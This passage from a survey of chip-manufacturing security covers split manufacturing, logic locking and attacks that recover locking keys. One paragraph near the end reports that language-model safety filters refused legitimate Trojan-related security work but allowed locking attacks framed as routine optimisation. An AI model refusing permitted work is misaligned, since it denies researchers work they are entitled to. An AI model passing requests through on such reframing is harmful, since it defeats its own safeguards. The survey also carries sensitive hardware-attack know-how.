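| Detours and decoys | 92% to 79% (c432) | – | – | 0.23% |
| Grouping unconnected gates | 13% to 2% (c7552) | 60% | 50% | 18% |
| Scrambled netlist | 94% to 0% (c7552) | – | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| Concerted lifting | 98% to 0% (c7552) | 9.2% | 10.7% | 15% |
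| k-security by lifting wires | No attack tested | 200% | – | 200% |

Scrambling the netlist appears to offer the most protection for its overhead, although the evidence comes from small circuits and from attacks that were not designed to counter it. Most of these defences exist only as computer layouts. Perez and Pagliarini found that few researchers had tested theirs in silicon.

Vaidyanathan's team was an exception. It noticed that memories are easy to recognise even without their upper wiring, because they consist of the same few cells in a regular pattern. An attacker who recognises a memory can infer most of its missing connections. The team replaced the standard memory blocks with memories built from ordinary logic gates and customised for one application. On its 130 nm test chips, these took up 75% of the area of conventional memories and used 88% of the power at the same speed. The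 savings came from customising the memories, not from splitting production.

### Which harms it stops

Hidden wiring that is impossible to guess prevents copying, overproduction and targeted Trojans, provided the two foundries do not cooperate. It does not prevent random Trojans, early wear or a halt in deliveries.

When an attacker can guess only some of the hidden wiring, the risk depends on how much of it the attack requires. A foundry that wants to sell surplus chips must get nearly every hidden connection right, and the c3540 result shows how badly a circuit can fail even with 85% of them correct. A Trojan may require only a few wires. Suppose it depends on ten hidden connections and the attacker's guesses are independent. The chance of getting all ten right is 66% if each guess is 96% reliable, 2% at 68%, and about one in ten trillion at 5%.

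Real guesses are not independent, because short wires in a regular block are much easier to restore than long ones that cross the chip. An attacker could choose a target where the guesses are likely to be good. Researchers have not settled how useful a partly recovered netlist is, but Perez and Pagliarini point out that many designs contain the same block several times. An attacker who reconstructs one copy may be able to fill in the others, and encryption circuits often have such repetition. A low average success rate is therefore better evidence that a split prevents overproduction than that it keeps a Trojan away from the encryption key.

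## Logic locking and the attack that recovers its key

With logic locking, a single untrusted foundry can make the whole chip, including all its wiring, because the chip works only after the owner loads a secret key into it. The designer adds gates with extra inputs, called key inputs, which receive the bits of the key. *Keynote*, a survey of the field by Chakraborty, Jayasankaran and colleagues, traces the method to EPIC (Ending Piracy of Integrated Circuits), which Roy, Koushanfar and Markov proposed in 2008.

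### Key gates

EPIC's key gates are XOR and XNOR gates inserted into existing wires. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate outputs 1 when they are equal. Each key gate takes the wire's original signal as one input and a key bit as the other. An XOR gate passes the signal unchanged when the key bit is 0 and inverts it when the bit is 1, while an XNOR gate does the opposite.

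Consider a small circuit that computes y = (a AND b) OR c. The designer puts an XOR gate with key bit k1 after the AND gate, and an XNOR gate with key bit k2 at the output. The locked circuit computes

y = (((a AND b) XOR k1) OR c) XNOR k2

and the correct key is (k1, k2) = (0, 1), which makes both key gates pass their signals unchanged.

Other types of gate can reveal the key. *Logic Locking*, a conference tutorial by Guin and Subramanyan (2019), gives the example of AND gates. An AND gate passes a signal only when its other input is 1, so anyone who sees a key input entering an AND gate knows that the bit is 1. XOR and XNOR gates would also reveal the key if designers always used XOR for a 0 and XNOR for a 1, as in the small circuit above. EPIC therefore adds inverters after some key gates and merges them into the surrounding logic. An XOR gate followed by an inverter needs a key bit of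 1 to pass its signal unchanged, so the type of gate no longer reveals the bit.

EPIC chooses the positions of the key gates at random, but avoids places where the extra delay would make the chip too slow.

### Loading the key

The owner can have finished chips sent to a trusted site and load the key there. EPIC also allows activation at a distance, using public-key cryptography. In such a system each party has a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message, and a private key, which decrypts it. The private key can also sign messages, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. As Chakraborty and colleagues describe it, the protocol has four steps:

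1. The designer locks the circuit with a common key, the same for every chip of that design, and builds the designer's own public key into the chip.
2. When the foundry first powers up a chip, the chip generates its own pair of keys from a random number. The foundry sends the chip's public key to the designer.
3. The designer encrypts the common key with the chip's public key and signs the result.
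4. The chip checks the signature, decrypts the message and obtains the common key.

Each message works on only one chip. A foundry that made 12,000 chips for an order of 10,000 would need the designer's help to activate the extra 2,000, and the designer can count the requests.

The chip keeps the locking key in a memory that resists reading and tampering. Locking depends on this protection, since anyone who could read the memory of one chip would have the key that all the chips share. Some commercial memories of this kind have sensors and protective meshes, and erase their contents when they detect an attack. They hold at least a few kilobytes, and a locking key needs only a few hundred bits.

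Koontz (2008) objected in a mailing-list post, *Unique locks on microchips could reduce hardware piracy*, that EPIC seemed to assume the pirate had no access to the design tools, the factory or the place where chips are tested and programmed. The objection is too broad, because EPIC is meant for chips made in an untrusted factory, but it is partly right. In the four steps above, the designer cannot tell whether a public key came from a chip or from a computer at the foundry. The foundry could generate its own pair of keys, send the designer the public one and decrypt the reply. Researchers have since proposed stronger versions of the protocol.

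### Which harms locking is meant to stop

Locking mainly defends against overproduction and design theft. Surplus chips do not work without the key, and a copied layout describes a circuit whose exact function the thief does not know. Chakraborty and colleagues add that locking makes it harder to find a safe place for a Trojan. Like split manufacturing, locking does not protect against random Trojans, early wear or halted deliveries.

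According to the survey, locking also protects against more kinds of attacker than split manufacturing, which guards only against the foundry. Locking can guard against a dishonest test facility, a company that builds the circuit into a larger chip, or a buyer who takes the chip apart, as well as the foundry.

However, the foundry sees far more of a locked circuit than of a split one. A few hundred key gates in a large encryption block would probably not hide its repeated structure, and Perez and Pagliarini's attacker needed only to recognise such a block. Locking therefore probably protects less well against Trojans than against overproduction.

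### Recovering the key bit by bit

In 2012 Rajendran and colleagues showed that an attacker with an oracle, a working chip on which they can test chosen inputs, could recover the key one bit at a time. The attacker looks for an input that carries a single key bit to the output.

The small circuit has no defence against this. Setting c to 1 makes the OR gate output 1 whatever k1 is, so the circuit's output equals k2. The attacker applies a = 0, b = 0, c = 1 to the oracle and gets 1, so k2 = 1. Because k2 = 1, the circuit's output equals k1 when all three inputs are 0. The oracle outputs 0 for those inputs, so k1 = 0.

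Designers responded with "strong logic locking", which places key gates so that they interfere with one another. An input then reveals a key bit only if the attacker already knows or controls another key bit.

### The SAT attack

Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015), in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, found a way round this defence. Their attack does not need to isolate any bit, because it eliminates wrong keys as wholes. It starts with every possible key as a candidate and proceeds as follows:

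1. Find a distinguishing input, one for which two of the remaining keys give different outputs.
2. Apply that input to the oracle and record the output.
3. Discard every key that would have given a different output.
4. Repeat until no distinguishing input exists, then return any remaining key.

The returned key always unlocks the circuit. The true key matches the oracle's output on every input, so the attacker never discards it. Once the remaining keys all give the same output on every input, they must behave exactly like the true one, even if some have different bits.

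A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to list. The attacker instead describes them with a logical formula and gives it to a SAT solver, the kind of program that Chen and Vemuri used against split chips. Let C(X, K, Y) be true exactly when the locked circuit, given input X and key K, outputs Y. To find a distinguishing input, the solver looks for values that satisfy

C(X, K, Y) ∧ C(X, K′, Y′) ∧ (Y ≠ Y′)

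where K and K′ are two keys and ∧ means "and". If the oracle answers input X₁ with output Y₁, the attacker adds

C(X₁, K, Y₁) ∧ C(X₁, K′, Y₁)

to the formula. Any keys that the solver finds from then on must give that answer too, so step 3 takes place without anyone listing the discarded keys.

Translating a circuit into such a formula is straightforward, because each gate becomes a few short conditions. For example, a gate that computes r = p AND q becomes

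(¬p ∨ ¬q ∨ r) ∧ (p ∨ ¬r) ∧ (q ∨ ¬r)

where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". No known method solves every formula of this kind quickly. But Guin and Subramanyan point out that modern solvers regularly handle practical ones with millions of variables.

### The attack on a two-bit key

The small circuit has only four possible keys, so a table can show what the solver would otherwise work out from the formula.

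| Input (a, b, c) | Oracle | Key (0,0) | Key (0,1) | Key (1,0) | Key (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000, 010 or 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 001, 011 or 101 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the solver first returns 000, on which keys (0,0) and (0,1) disagree. The oracle outputs 0, so the attacker discards (0,0) and (1,1), which both give 1. The two remaining keys disagree on 001. The oracle outputs 1, which eliminates (1,0) and leaves the correct key, (0,1). With one key left, no distinguishing input exists, so the attack ends after two queries.

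An attacker who tried all four inputs with c = 0 would still have two possible keys left, because key (1,0) inverts the signal at both key gates and the inversions cancel out. When c = 1, the OR gate blocks the first inversion and the second produces a wrong output. Guin and Subramanyan give a similar example to show why random inputs are unreliable. An attacker using random inputs would also not know when to stop, whereas the solver can prove that no distinguishing input remains.

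### How many circuits it broke

Subramanyan and colleagues tested their attack on 441 circuits locked with six published schemes. It recovered a working key for 418 of them, or 95%, and every scheme proved vulnerable. When the attack does not finish, their second algorithm can still recover some key bits.

According to Chakraborty and colleagues, 250 or fewer queries were enough for 90% of the circuits. *Security analysis of Anti-SAT* (Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2017) reports that the attack broke all the existing techniques within a few hours. The solver's calculations must take nearly all of that time, since a chip can process 250 inputs almost instantly.

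The 95% figure comes from test circuits, not whole commercial chips, so it is not an estimate of how many real products an attacker could unlock. The result still discredited the schemes. According to *Late Breaking Results* (2024), the SAT attack has become a standard test for new locking methods.

### Why so few queries are enough

Each answer from the oracle works like an equation that the key bits must satisfy. *Complexity Analysis of the SAT Attack on Logic Locking* (2022) illustrates this with a circuit with one output and a three-bit key. The first answer requires k0 to be the opposite of (NOT k1) AND k2, which eliminates four of the eight keys. The second answer eliminates two more, and the third leaves only the correct key.

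If every answer halved the number of candidates, an n-bit key would take about n queries, even though it has 2ⁿ possible values. A query can rule out more candidates when the circuit has several outputs, because it may reveal the effects of different key bits at different outputs. In the same study, the attack needed only 76 queries to find the 192-bit key that locked the test circuit c880. It needed 80 to find a key of just 50 bits when the locked circuit was the largest part of c880 that feeds a single output.

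Longer keys are therefore a poor defence. The number of queries grew roughly in proportion to key length in all nine circuit parts tested, and sometimes an extra bit made the attack easier. For part of c432, a 76-bit key took 138 queries, while a 77-bit key took only 98. Adding a key gate changes which inputs the solver finds, and some inputs rule out many more keys than others.

Earlier designers also made the attacker's work easier by trying to make wrong keys as disruptive as possible. Chakraborty and colleagues describe schemes that place key gates where a wrong key corrupts about half of the output bits. This makes a stolen chip useless without its key, but it also lets an attacker rule out many wrong keys with a single query.

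Camouflaged chips have the same weakness. Their designers make gates with different functions look alike, but an attacker can treat each gate's unknown function as a set of key bits. *Integrated Circuit (IC) Decamouflaging* reports that surprisingly few inputs are enough to identify the gates in realistic circuits.

### Circuits that resist

Some circuits resist the attack because each query eliminates very few keys. Guin and Subramanyan point to c2670, a small circuit that proved harder to attack than any other in the 2015 experiments, including multipliers and a circuit for the encryption standard DES. It was hard because of an AND tree, a group of AND gates that together output 1 only if all their inputs are 1.

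If a designer puts a key gate on each of an AND tree's N inputs, only one key makes the tree output 1 for any given input. Unless that key is correct, the oracle's tree outputs 0 and the attacker can discard only that key. Finding the right key takes about 2ᴺ/2 queries on average, or roughly half a million when N = 20. Large AND trees are rare in ordinary circuits, but designers soon began adding them to resist the attack.

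Multipliers are hard to attack for a different reason. They need few queries, but the formulas are hard to solve. *Complexity Analysis of the SAT Attack on Logic Locking* says that Subramanyan and colleagues left out the multiplier c6288 for this reason. This is consistent with the tutorial's account if their benchmarks included other multipliers. The later study attacked the largest single-output part of c6288 and timed the search for distinguishing inputs separately from the final proof that none remained.

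| Key bits | Queries | Finding the inputs (seconds) | Final proof (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 86 |
| 25 | 20 | 2.5 | 86 |
| 45 | 41 | 18 | 1,112 |
| 50 | 37 | 6 | 78 |
| 55 | 45 | 57 | 1,132 |

The attack succeeded every time, and the longest of these runs took about 20 minutes. With the 55-bit key, the attack had eliminated every wrong key after about a minute and spent the rest of the time confirming that none were left. This proof matters less to an attacker than to a researcher, because an attacker could stop the solver early and test any remaining key on a large number of inputs.

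A multiplier of this size is therefore only a modest obstacle to the attack, though larger multipliers or longer keys could make it harder. The study suggests that designers should try to make finding each distinguishing input as hard as the final proof was here.

### When a foundry has what the attack needs

The attack needs the locked netlist and an activated chip to use as an oracle. *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (2017) notes that a foundry can always extract the netlist from the layout. Guin and Subramanyan also assume that the foundry can tell the key inputs from the ordinary ones. They answer "Maybe" to whether it can buy an activated chip, so they distinguish a passive foundry, which has only the design, from an active one, which also has a working chip.

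If the chip is sold openly, the foundry can become an active attacker by buying a single product. As with a split chip, locking then protects only the first production run, and not even that if an earlier product used the same locked circuit and key.

EPIC's separate message for each chip does not prevent the attack, because the attacker recovers the key that all the chips share. The signature still stops a foundry from sending that key to its surplus chips. But the foundry could alter the layout to connect the key inputs permanently to the right values, then make chips that need no activation.

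A working chip is also less useful to an attacker who cannot control the values inside it. The formula C describes logic without memory, but most chips contain registers that hold values from one clock tick to the next. An attacker can set and read those registers through the scan chains used for testing, and then attack the logic between them. Guin and Subramanyan describe a design that blocks reading through the scan chains once the chip has its key.

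Blocking test access through the scan chains probably makes this kind of attack on circuits with memory harder without ruling it out. Kasarabada, Chen and Vemuri write in *On SAT-Based Attacks On Encrypted Sequential Logic Circuits* that defenders tend to assume the attack requires such access. That assumption may be too optimistic, because Chakraborty and colleagues list attacks based on bounded model checking, which analyses a circuit's behaviour over a limited number of clock ticks.

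A foundry has more difficulty getting a working copy of a closely held chip, such as the encryption chip for a military radio. It cannot order one from a distributor, and if the owner activates every chip at a trusted site, the foundry may never handle one that works. DARPA has funded a programme called Obfuscated Manufacturing of GPS to develop locking against untrusted foundries. The foundry could still get an oracle from a captured or stolen radio, or from an insider at the activation site. One chip would be enough, and the attack might need only a few hundred queries. The owner therefore has to keep track of every working chip for as long as the foundry could benefit from the key.

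The owner may also give the foundry some of the oracle's answers, in the list of expected outputs for testing finished chips. If the owner prepared that list using the correct key, it contains the unlocked circuit's outputs. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a "hill-climbing" attack that starts with a guessed key, flips one bit at a time and keeps each change that brings the circuit's outputs closer to those on the list.

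Owners can avoid this leak by having the foundry test chips without the secret key. Guin and Subramanyan describe a design that allows this. With a 128-bit key, it increased the area of six test circuits by 0.8% to 7.8%, and the tests still covered almost exactly the same share of possible manufacturing faults.

Even without an oracle or test data, an attacker can learn something about the key from the netlist. In the "de-synthesis" attack, also described in the survey, the attacker tries different keys, reruns the design software for each one and looks for the result that most resembles the locked netlist. Against randomly placed key gates, this recovered about 65% of the key bits, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. At that rate, about 45 bits of a 128-bit key would still be wrong, and the attacker would not know which ones.

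## Logic locking since the SAT attack

The SAT attack works because one query to a working chip can rule out a large share of the wrong keys. Designers responded with locks that make each query rule out as few wrong keys as possible. Two of these were SARLock, which appeared in 2016, the year after the attack, and Anti-SAT, which appeared at about the same time.

### One wrong key per query

SARLock adds a comparator that inverts the circuit's output when the input matches the loaded key, unless that key is the correct one. Each wrong key causes an error on exactly one input, and a query with that input eliminates only that key. Finding a k-bit key takes 2ᵏ − 1 queries, or seven in Chakraborty and colleagues' three-bit example. With a 64-bit key, the lock adds only 194 two-input gates, but an attacker making a billion queries a second would need about 585 years to find the key.

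Anti-SAT feeds the input X to two blocks of logic that compute opposite functions, g and ḡ. Each block first combines X with its own half of the key, K₁ or K₂:

Y = g(X ⊕ K₁) ∧ ḡ(X ⊕ K₂)

Here ⊕ means XOR, and the circuit inverts an internal signal whenever Y is 1. If the two halves of the key are equal, the blocks always give opposite answers, so Y stays at 0 and the circuit works normally. If they differ, Y is 1 for some inputs. Let n be the number of input bits and p the number of inputs for which g outputs 1. Chakraborty and colleagues give the minimum number of queries as

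(2²ⁿ − 2ⁿ) / (p(2ⁿ − p))

This equals 2ⁿ when p = 1. When g outputs 1 for half of all inputs, however, the minimum falls to about four.

### The price in wrong outputs

That fall reflects a general trade-off. A query eliminates exactly those wrong keys that give a wrong output for its input. If wrong keys give wrong outputs on an average fraction ε of inputs, a randomly chosen query eliminates an average fraction ε of the wrong keys. If a lock has 2ⁿ − 1 wrong keys and no query eliminates more than one, ε is at most 1/(2ⁿ − 1), or almost exactly 2⁻ⁿ.

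A pirated chip with a wrong key then almost always works. With SARLock, a random 64-bit key and a billion random inputs a second, it would make a mistake about once in 585 years. The two figures match because the property that forces the attacker to make so many queries also makes errors rare.

Conversely, wrong keys that err often can be eliminated with few queries. If every wrong key errs on at least a fraction ε of inputs, the expected number of wrong keys left after q random queries is at most 2ⁿ(1 − ε)^q for an n-bit key, which falls below 1 once q exceeds roughly 0.69n/ε. For a 128-bit key and errors on 1% of inputs, about 8,800 queries are enough. This count excludes the time a solver needs to process the answers, so a designer could still try to make each answer harder to process.

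### Removing the lock, or settling for a nearly correct key

SARLock and Anti-SAT leave the original circuit intact beside the protection logic, so an attacker may not need to find the correct key. The comparator in a 64-bit SARLock outputs 1 for only one input in 2⁶⁴, so an attacker can search the netlist for a signal that is almost always 0 and disconnect it, which restores the original design. The bypass attack instead keeps a randomly chosen wrong key and adds a small circuit to correct the output for the few inputs where that key produces errors.

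Designers tried combining SARLock with older key gates that cause frequent errors. Two approximate attacks exploit the difference in error rates between the two parts. AppSAT stops the SAT attack once the error rate falls below a chosen limit. Double DIP uses only inputs that eliminate at least two wrong keys, and stops when no such inputs are left. Either attack removes most of the protection the older key gates provide and leaves the attacker with a chip that rarely errs, which may be good enough for someone selling surplus consumer chips.

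### Stripping out part of the function

*Provably-Secure Logic Locking* (Yasin, Sengupta and colleagues, 2017) introduced stripped-functionality logic locking (SFLL) to defend against removal attacks. The designer changes the circuit so that it gives wrong outputs for certain protected inputs, then adds a restore unit that corrects them when it has the right key. *Threats on Logic Locking* (2019) explains that an attacker who removes the restore unit is left with a circuit that still gives those wrong outputs.

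In the version called SFLL-HD, an input is protected if it differs from the secret k-bit key in exactly h positions. With C(k,h) standing for the number of ways to choose those positions, Chakraborty and colleagues give these formulas:

- number of protected inputs: C(k,h)
- resistance to the SAT attack, in bits: k − ⌈log₂ C(k,h)⌉
- error rate: C(k,h)/2ᵏ

A resistance of s bits means that the attack needs about 2ˢ queries. The table applies the formulas to a 64-bit key.

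| h | Protected inputs | Queries needed | Inputs on which the stripped circuit errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 8 | 4.4 × 10⁹ | 2.1 billion | 1 in 4.2 billion |
| 16 | 4.9 × 10¹⁴ | 33,000 | 1 in 38,000 |
| 32 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 8 | 1 in 10 |

SFLL thus prevents clean removal but still faces the trade-off. A variant called SFLL-flex makes better use of the few errors by letting the designer choose which inputs to protect. One rare error could make a pirated chip worthless if it affected, say, the command that starts a machine.

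SFLL-HD was the first locking technique that researchers demonstrated in silicon. They built a microcontroller around an ARM Cortex-M0, a small commercial processor core, and locked its program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction. A wrong key halted the program. But the chip combined older key gates with SFLL-HD at h = 0, which protects a single input pattern, so the older gates probably caused most of the disruption.

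### Finding the key in the circuit's structure

SFLL-HD has to build the protected pattern into the part of the circuit that strips the function. Sirone and Subramanyan (2018), in *Functional Analysis Attacks on Logic Locking*, used this to recover keys. Their example is a circuit with inputs a, b, c and d and the protected input 1001. The designer adds a gate that computes

F = a ∧ ¬b ∧ ¬c ∧ d

and inverts the circuit's output when F is 1. The correct key is also 1001, so anyone who finds F can read the key from the positions of the NOT signs.

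In a real netlist, design software has merged F with thousands of other gates. The FALL attack searches for a gate that behaves as F must. Changing a from 0 to 1 can never change F from 1 to 0, while changing b from 0 to 1 can never change F from 0 to 1. Testing each input this way reveals one key bit. When h is greater than 0, the attack uses other properties of the stripping function.

Sirone and Subramanyan's attack defeated 65 of 80 locked circuits. For 58 of these, it produced a single candidate key, so the attacker needed the netlist but no working chip. For the other seven, it produced a short list, and the researchers used a working chip to pick the right key. Their method of confirming a key can also check guesses from other attacks, even on locks that resist the ordinary SAT attack.

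This matters most for chips that are not on sale, because a foundry always has the netlist. But *GNNUnlock* (2020) points out that this attack and a similar one worked only for certain settings of SFLL-HD, and proposes a graph neural network that recognises the protection logic of several schemes without an oracle. An earlier machine-learning attack, SAIL, compared netlists from before and after the design software had processed the key gates. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, it recovered up to 94% of key bits when the software had made small local changes, but only about 49% after larger ones, about the same as guessing.

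Designers responded with SFLL-fault, a variant that FALL was not designed to attack. It removes logic from the original circuit instead of adding a stripping unit, so an attacker has to work out what is missing. Chakraborty and colleagues put the number of possible functions at 2^(2ᵏ) for a k-bit key.

### Making each query harder to process

Full-Lock and its successor InterLock avoid the trade-off in another way. They let wrong keys cause many errors but insert a structure that slows the SAT solver down. In Full-Lock, the structure is a network of switches that carries some of the circuit's signals. Three key bits determine whether each switch swaps its two signals and whether it inverts either of them. A network with 32 signals has 32!, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, possible arrangements.

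McDaniel, Zuzak and Srivastava (2024), in *Removal of SAT-Hard Instances in Logic Obfuscation Through Inference of Functionality*, trace the network's connections one at a time. Changing one signal entering the network changes exactly one signal leaving it, which shows that the two are connected. Learning the whole arrangement takes N + 1 such tests for N signals, or 33 in this case. A finished chip does not expose the network directly, so the attacker looks for chip inputs that change only one signal entering the network, then works out from the chip's outputs which signal leaving it changed. The attacker then uses an ordinary SAT attack to look for any connections still unknown.

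The method unlocked test circuits protected by Full-Lock. For InterLock, which moves some of the original gates into the switches, McDaniel and colleagues instead prove mathematically that the attack needs only a polynomial number of tests. They also suggest a repair in which the designer puts functions of several signals inside the network, so that each output no longer depends on one input alone.

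### Locking registers and scan chains

All of these schemes lock logic without memory. Sequential locking instead adds extra states to a circuit's registers. In one such scheme, HARPOON, the chip starts in a useless state and reaches normal operation only after receiving a secret sequence of inputs. But the chip can't return to the extra states afterwards, so an attacker who reconstructs the state diagram can distinguish them from the normal states. The attacker can then find the secret sequence, or change the registers' starting values so that the chip begins in normal operation. Later schemes mix the extra and normal states to make this harder.

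Other designers lock the scan chains, which give the SAT attack access to a chip's registers. *Security Assessment of Dynamically Obfuscated Scan Chain Against Oracle-guided Attacks* (2021) describes a design that scrambles scan data. SAT attacks on its test circuits ran out of time, and the protection added less than 1% to area and power. However, attacks such as ScanSAT and DynUnlock target scrambled scan chains, and scrambling does not protect against attacks that need only the netlist.

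### Reading the key from a working chip

An attacker with laboratory equipment may be able to succeed without analyzing the logic. Rahman, Tajik and colleagues questioned the assumption that a stored key is safe in *The Key is Left under the Mat*. Lavdas, Rahman and colleagues describe the back of a chip as increasingly open to attack in *On Optical Attacks Making Logic Obfuscation Fragile*. Engineers already use optical probing to find faults in chips. They shine a laser through the silicon and detect small changes in the reflected light as transistors switch.

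An attacker can unlock a circuit after reading only part of its key. The *CLAP Attack* combines optical probing with a SAT attack. On benchmark circuits locked with four schemes, the probing determined 60.6% of the key bits and narrowed down another 10.3%. The SAT solver then found the correct key in under 30 minutes, and the attack unlocked every circuit.

In *A critical view on the real-world security of logic locking*, Engels, Hoffmann and Paar (2022) argue that such attacks exploit a weakness of all locks, which is that the key must stay in registers for as long as the chip runs because the circuit malfunctions without it. A chip usually loads an encryption key into its registers only when needed and clears it afterwards. Because the locking key's signal never changes, the attacker can measure it slowly. The key registers are also fairly easy to find in the netlist, because they receive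 data only from the key memory and only when the chip starts.

Their second argument is that a foundry can alter the masks. Foundries routinely repair mask defects, and Engels and colleagues propose using the same equipment to connect a single wire to a nearby power line. This could defeat EPIC's activation protocol, in which every chip generates its own keys from a random number. After completing the genuine order, the foundry changes the masks so that the random number is always the same and every surplus chip generates identical keys. When the designer remotely activates one of these chips, the activation message also unlocks all the others, without any probing. If the designer activates chips only at a trusted site, the foundry can instead read the locking key from a working chip and alter the masks to disable the signature check.

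Chakraborty and colleagues reply that an attacker who can probe a chip threatens all of its secrets, so the problem is wider than locking. They assume that other protections, such as shields over the wiring, will prevent probing. In *CONCEALING-Gate*, Rahman, Dipu and colleagues (2021) present logic cells that they report are highly resistant to optical probing. Engels and colleagues dismiss most such measures as "hotfixes" that make an attack harder without removing its cause.

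The critics have the better argument when the foundry acts as an organisation and can get a working chip. Pointing to shields doesn't show how a lock would survive changes to the masks, and the contrast with encryption keys weakens the reply that all secrets face the same danger. However, the critics' paper is a theoretical analysis, and they did not alter any masks. Their examples of mask repair come from processes around 20 to 32 nm, so it is less clear how difficult altering masks would be at newer nodes.

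Engels and colleagues also accept that locking stops most attackers, including a lone dishonest employee. It works best when the foundry is honest, the chip is not on public sale and the danger is someone else intercepting the layout. That protection is useful, but it is much less than the original promise of safe production in an untrusted factory.

### Defining what a secure lock is

Logic locking schemes have failed repeatedly, partly because designers often claimed security against known attacks without defining what an attacker must be unable to learn. Chhotaray and Shrimpton blame the lack of a foundation in provable security, and *On the Impossibility of Approximation-Resilient Circuit Locking* gives a similar explanation.

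In *Towards a Formal Treatment of Logic Locking*, Beerel, Georgiou and colleagues (2022) start from the aim that someone without the key should learn nothing about the original circuit. They found that earlier definitions either misstated this aim or lacked a "compositional" property, roughly that secure locks remain secure when combined.

Beerel and colleagues then proved that universal circuits meet their definitions. A universal circuit can compute any function up to a certain size, depending on its programming bits. If the foundry makes only the universal circuit and the designer keeps the bits secret, the layout reveals the design's maximum size but not its function. They also proved that any improvement on universal circuits must rely on cryptographic assumptions, namely that some mathematical problem is too hard for the attacker to solve.

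This gives designers a clear standard, but a circuit that could compute almost anything is much larger, and so more expensive, than one built for a single task. The definitions also assume that the attacker doesn't have the key, so a lock that meets them could still fail if the foundry read the key from a working chip.

### Replacing blocks with programmable fabric

Redaction applies the idea of a universal circuit to part of a chip. The designer replaces a sensitive block with programmable logic, and the trusted owner programs it after production. The programming data, called a bitstream, is the key. In coarse-grained redaction, the replacement is an embedded FPGA, a block of configurable circuitry inside the larger chip. In fine-grained redaction, look-up tables replace small groups of gates. A look-up table stores the output for every combination of its inputs, so a two-input table holds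 four bits and can compute any of the 16 possible functions of two inputs.

The extra bits and switches take up space. *CIPHR* (Dasgupta, Paria and Bhunia, 2026) describes embedded FPGAs as too large for many practical uses. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) reports that ARIANNA, a tool that chooses the size and layout of the embedded FPGA, reduces the added area by up to a factor of 3.3.

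Hiding the gates may not be enough if the wiring between blocks stays the same. An attack called LATTE searches a library of known designs for wiring that matches the protected design. It works better on standard blocks such as AES than on new designs, which would not be in the library. Dasgupta and colleagues report that LATTE defeats seven of the eight earlier redaction methods they list. Their own method builds on the eighth and randomises the connections and the sizes of the look-up tables. They did not test it against attackers who have a working chip or who physically read the bitstream.

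Transistor-level programming (TRAP) makes individual transistors in the fabric programmable. SAT attacks normally describe a circuit as gates, so they cannot be applied directly to TRAP. In *A TRAP for SAT*, Fowler, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) developed a way to describe the transistors as logical formulas and released the software. The attack then worked in principle, but the formulas were so complex that it could realistically break only the most trivial designs.

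This is good evidence that TRAP resists current SAT attacks, but a better description or a faster solver could change the result. The study does not cover physical attacks. A programmable fabric has to keep its programming in place while the chip runs, so the argument about constantly available keys probably applies too, though an attacker would have many more bits to read.

### New schemes and attacks in 2025 and 2026

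SCONE, presented in 2025, extends the ideas behind SFLL by adding m encoded inputs to a circuit's original n. Each new input is the XOR of some of the old ones. This was meant to increase the number of combinations an attacker must consider from 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ, but Saha, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking* that it does not. For example, if the original inputs are x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the new ones are x₁ ⊕ x₂ and x₂ ⊕ x₃, the first three values determine the other two, so only eight of the 32 combinations can occur.

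If the encoder is on the chip, an attacker can also recover its equations from the netlist by simulating n suitably chosen inputs and solving linear equations. This attack succeeded on every circuit tested, including a Cortex-M0. It removes the extra protection that SCONE was meant to add, but does not by itself reveal the locking key. Saha and colleagues propose a non-linear encoder that resisted the attacks they tried.

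Several new defences borrow from cryptography. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) combines locking with small ciphers, and *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking in System-on-Chip Designs* (2026) uses a type of encryption that allows computation on data without decrypting it. Both are too new for other researchers to have tested them much. An older scheme, LoPher, builds gates from the substitution tables of established ciphers. Its developers, Saha, Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty, write in *Systematic Design and Efficient Automated Implementation of Logic Locking* that they know of no successful attack on it. They expect attackers to eventually break any lock that lacks such a cryptographic foundation. They had earlier broken CAS-Lock, whose designers claimed that it stopped all existing attacks.

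*LLA* (2025) applies locking to the accelerator chips that run language models, so that a protected model works properly only on a chip with the right key. An attack using a working copy recovered models with at most 86% fidelity to the originals when the lock protected 256 neurons, and at most 38% when it protected 8,192. Judging by the first figure, a small key may leave a thief with a fairly useful model.

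Researchers also use language models to build and test locks. *LockForge* (2025) uses several cooperating models to turn published papers on locking into working code. Knechtel and colleagues describe another system, Hector, which checks that a locked circuit still computes the right function, runs SAT attacks on it and revises the design based on the results. They also report that safety filters on leading models refused legitimate security work that mentioned Trojans, but allowed attacks on locking that a user had described as routine work to make a circuit faster or smaller. Such tools will probably speed up both locking and attacks on it, but these sources do not describe a language model that has broken a lock in a commercial chip.

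### Use by industry and DARPA

Chakraborty and colleagues write that universities and industry are adopting locking. Their main commercial example is TrustChain, a set of tools from the design-software company Mentor Graphics that supports locking and camouflaging. They also mention a second research chip, a medical processor that analyses heart signals and derives a unique key from them. Intel has sold upgrades that turn on extra cache or other features already present in some processors, but they class this as a similar business model, not as logic locking.

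Besides running its programme for GPS chips, DARPA helped pay for the research on scrambled scan chains, and one of its staff co-wrote an overview of the field with Shamsi, Li and colleagues. There appears to be no public record of a mass-produced chip that depends on logic locking to stop its foundry from overproducing it, although a company or a military programme might have good reasons not to announce one.

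### What locking does against Trojans

Locking makes a circuit harder to understand, which can obstruct targeted Trojans but not random ones. Key gates can also reduce the number of rarely changing signals, which are the best places to hide a trigger. Chakraborty and colleagues describe another technique that adds false short paths to a circuit, so that testers can measure delays along more of its wires and notice the delay a Trojan adds.

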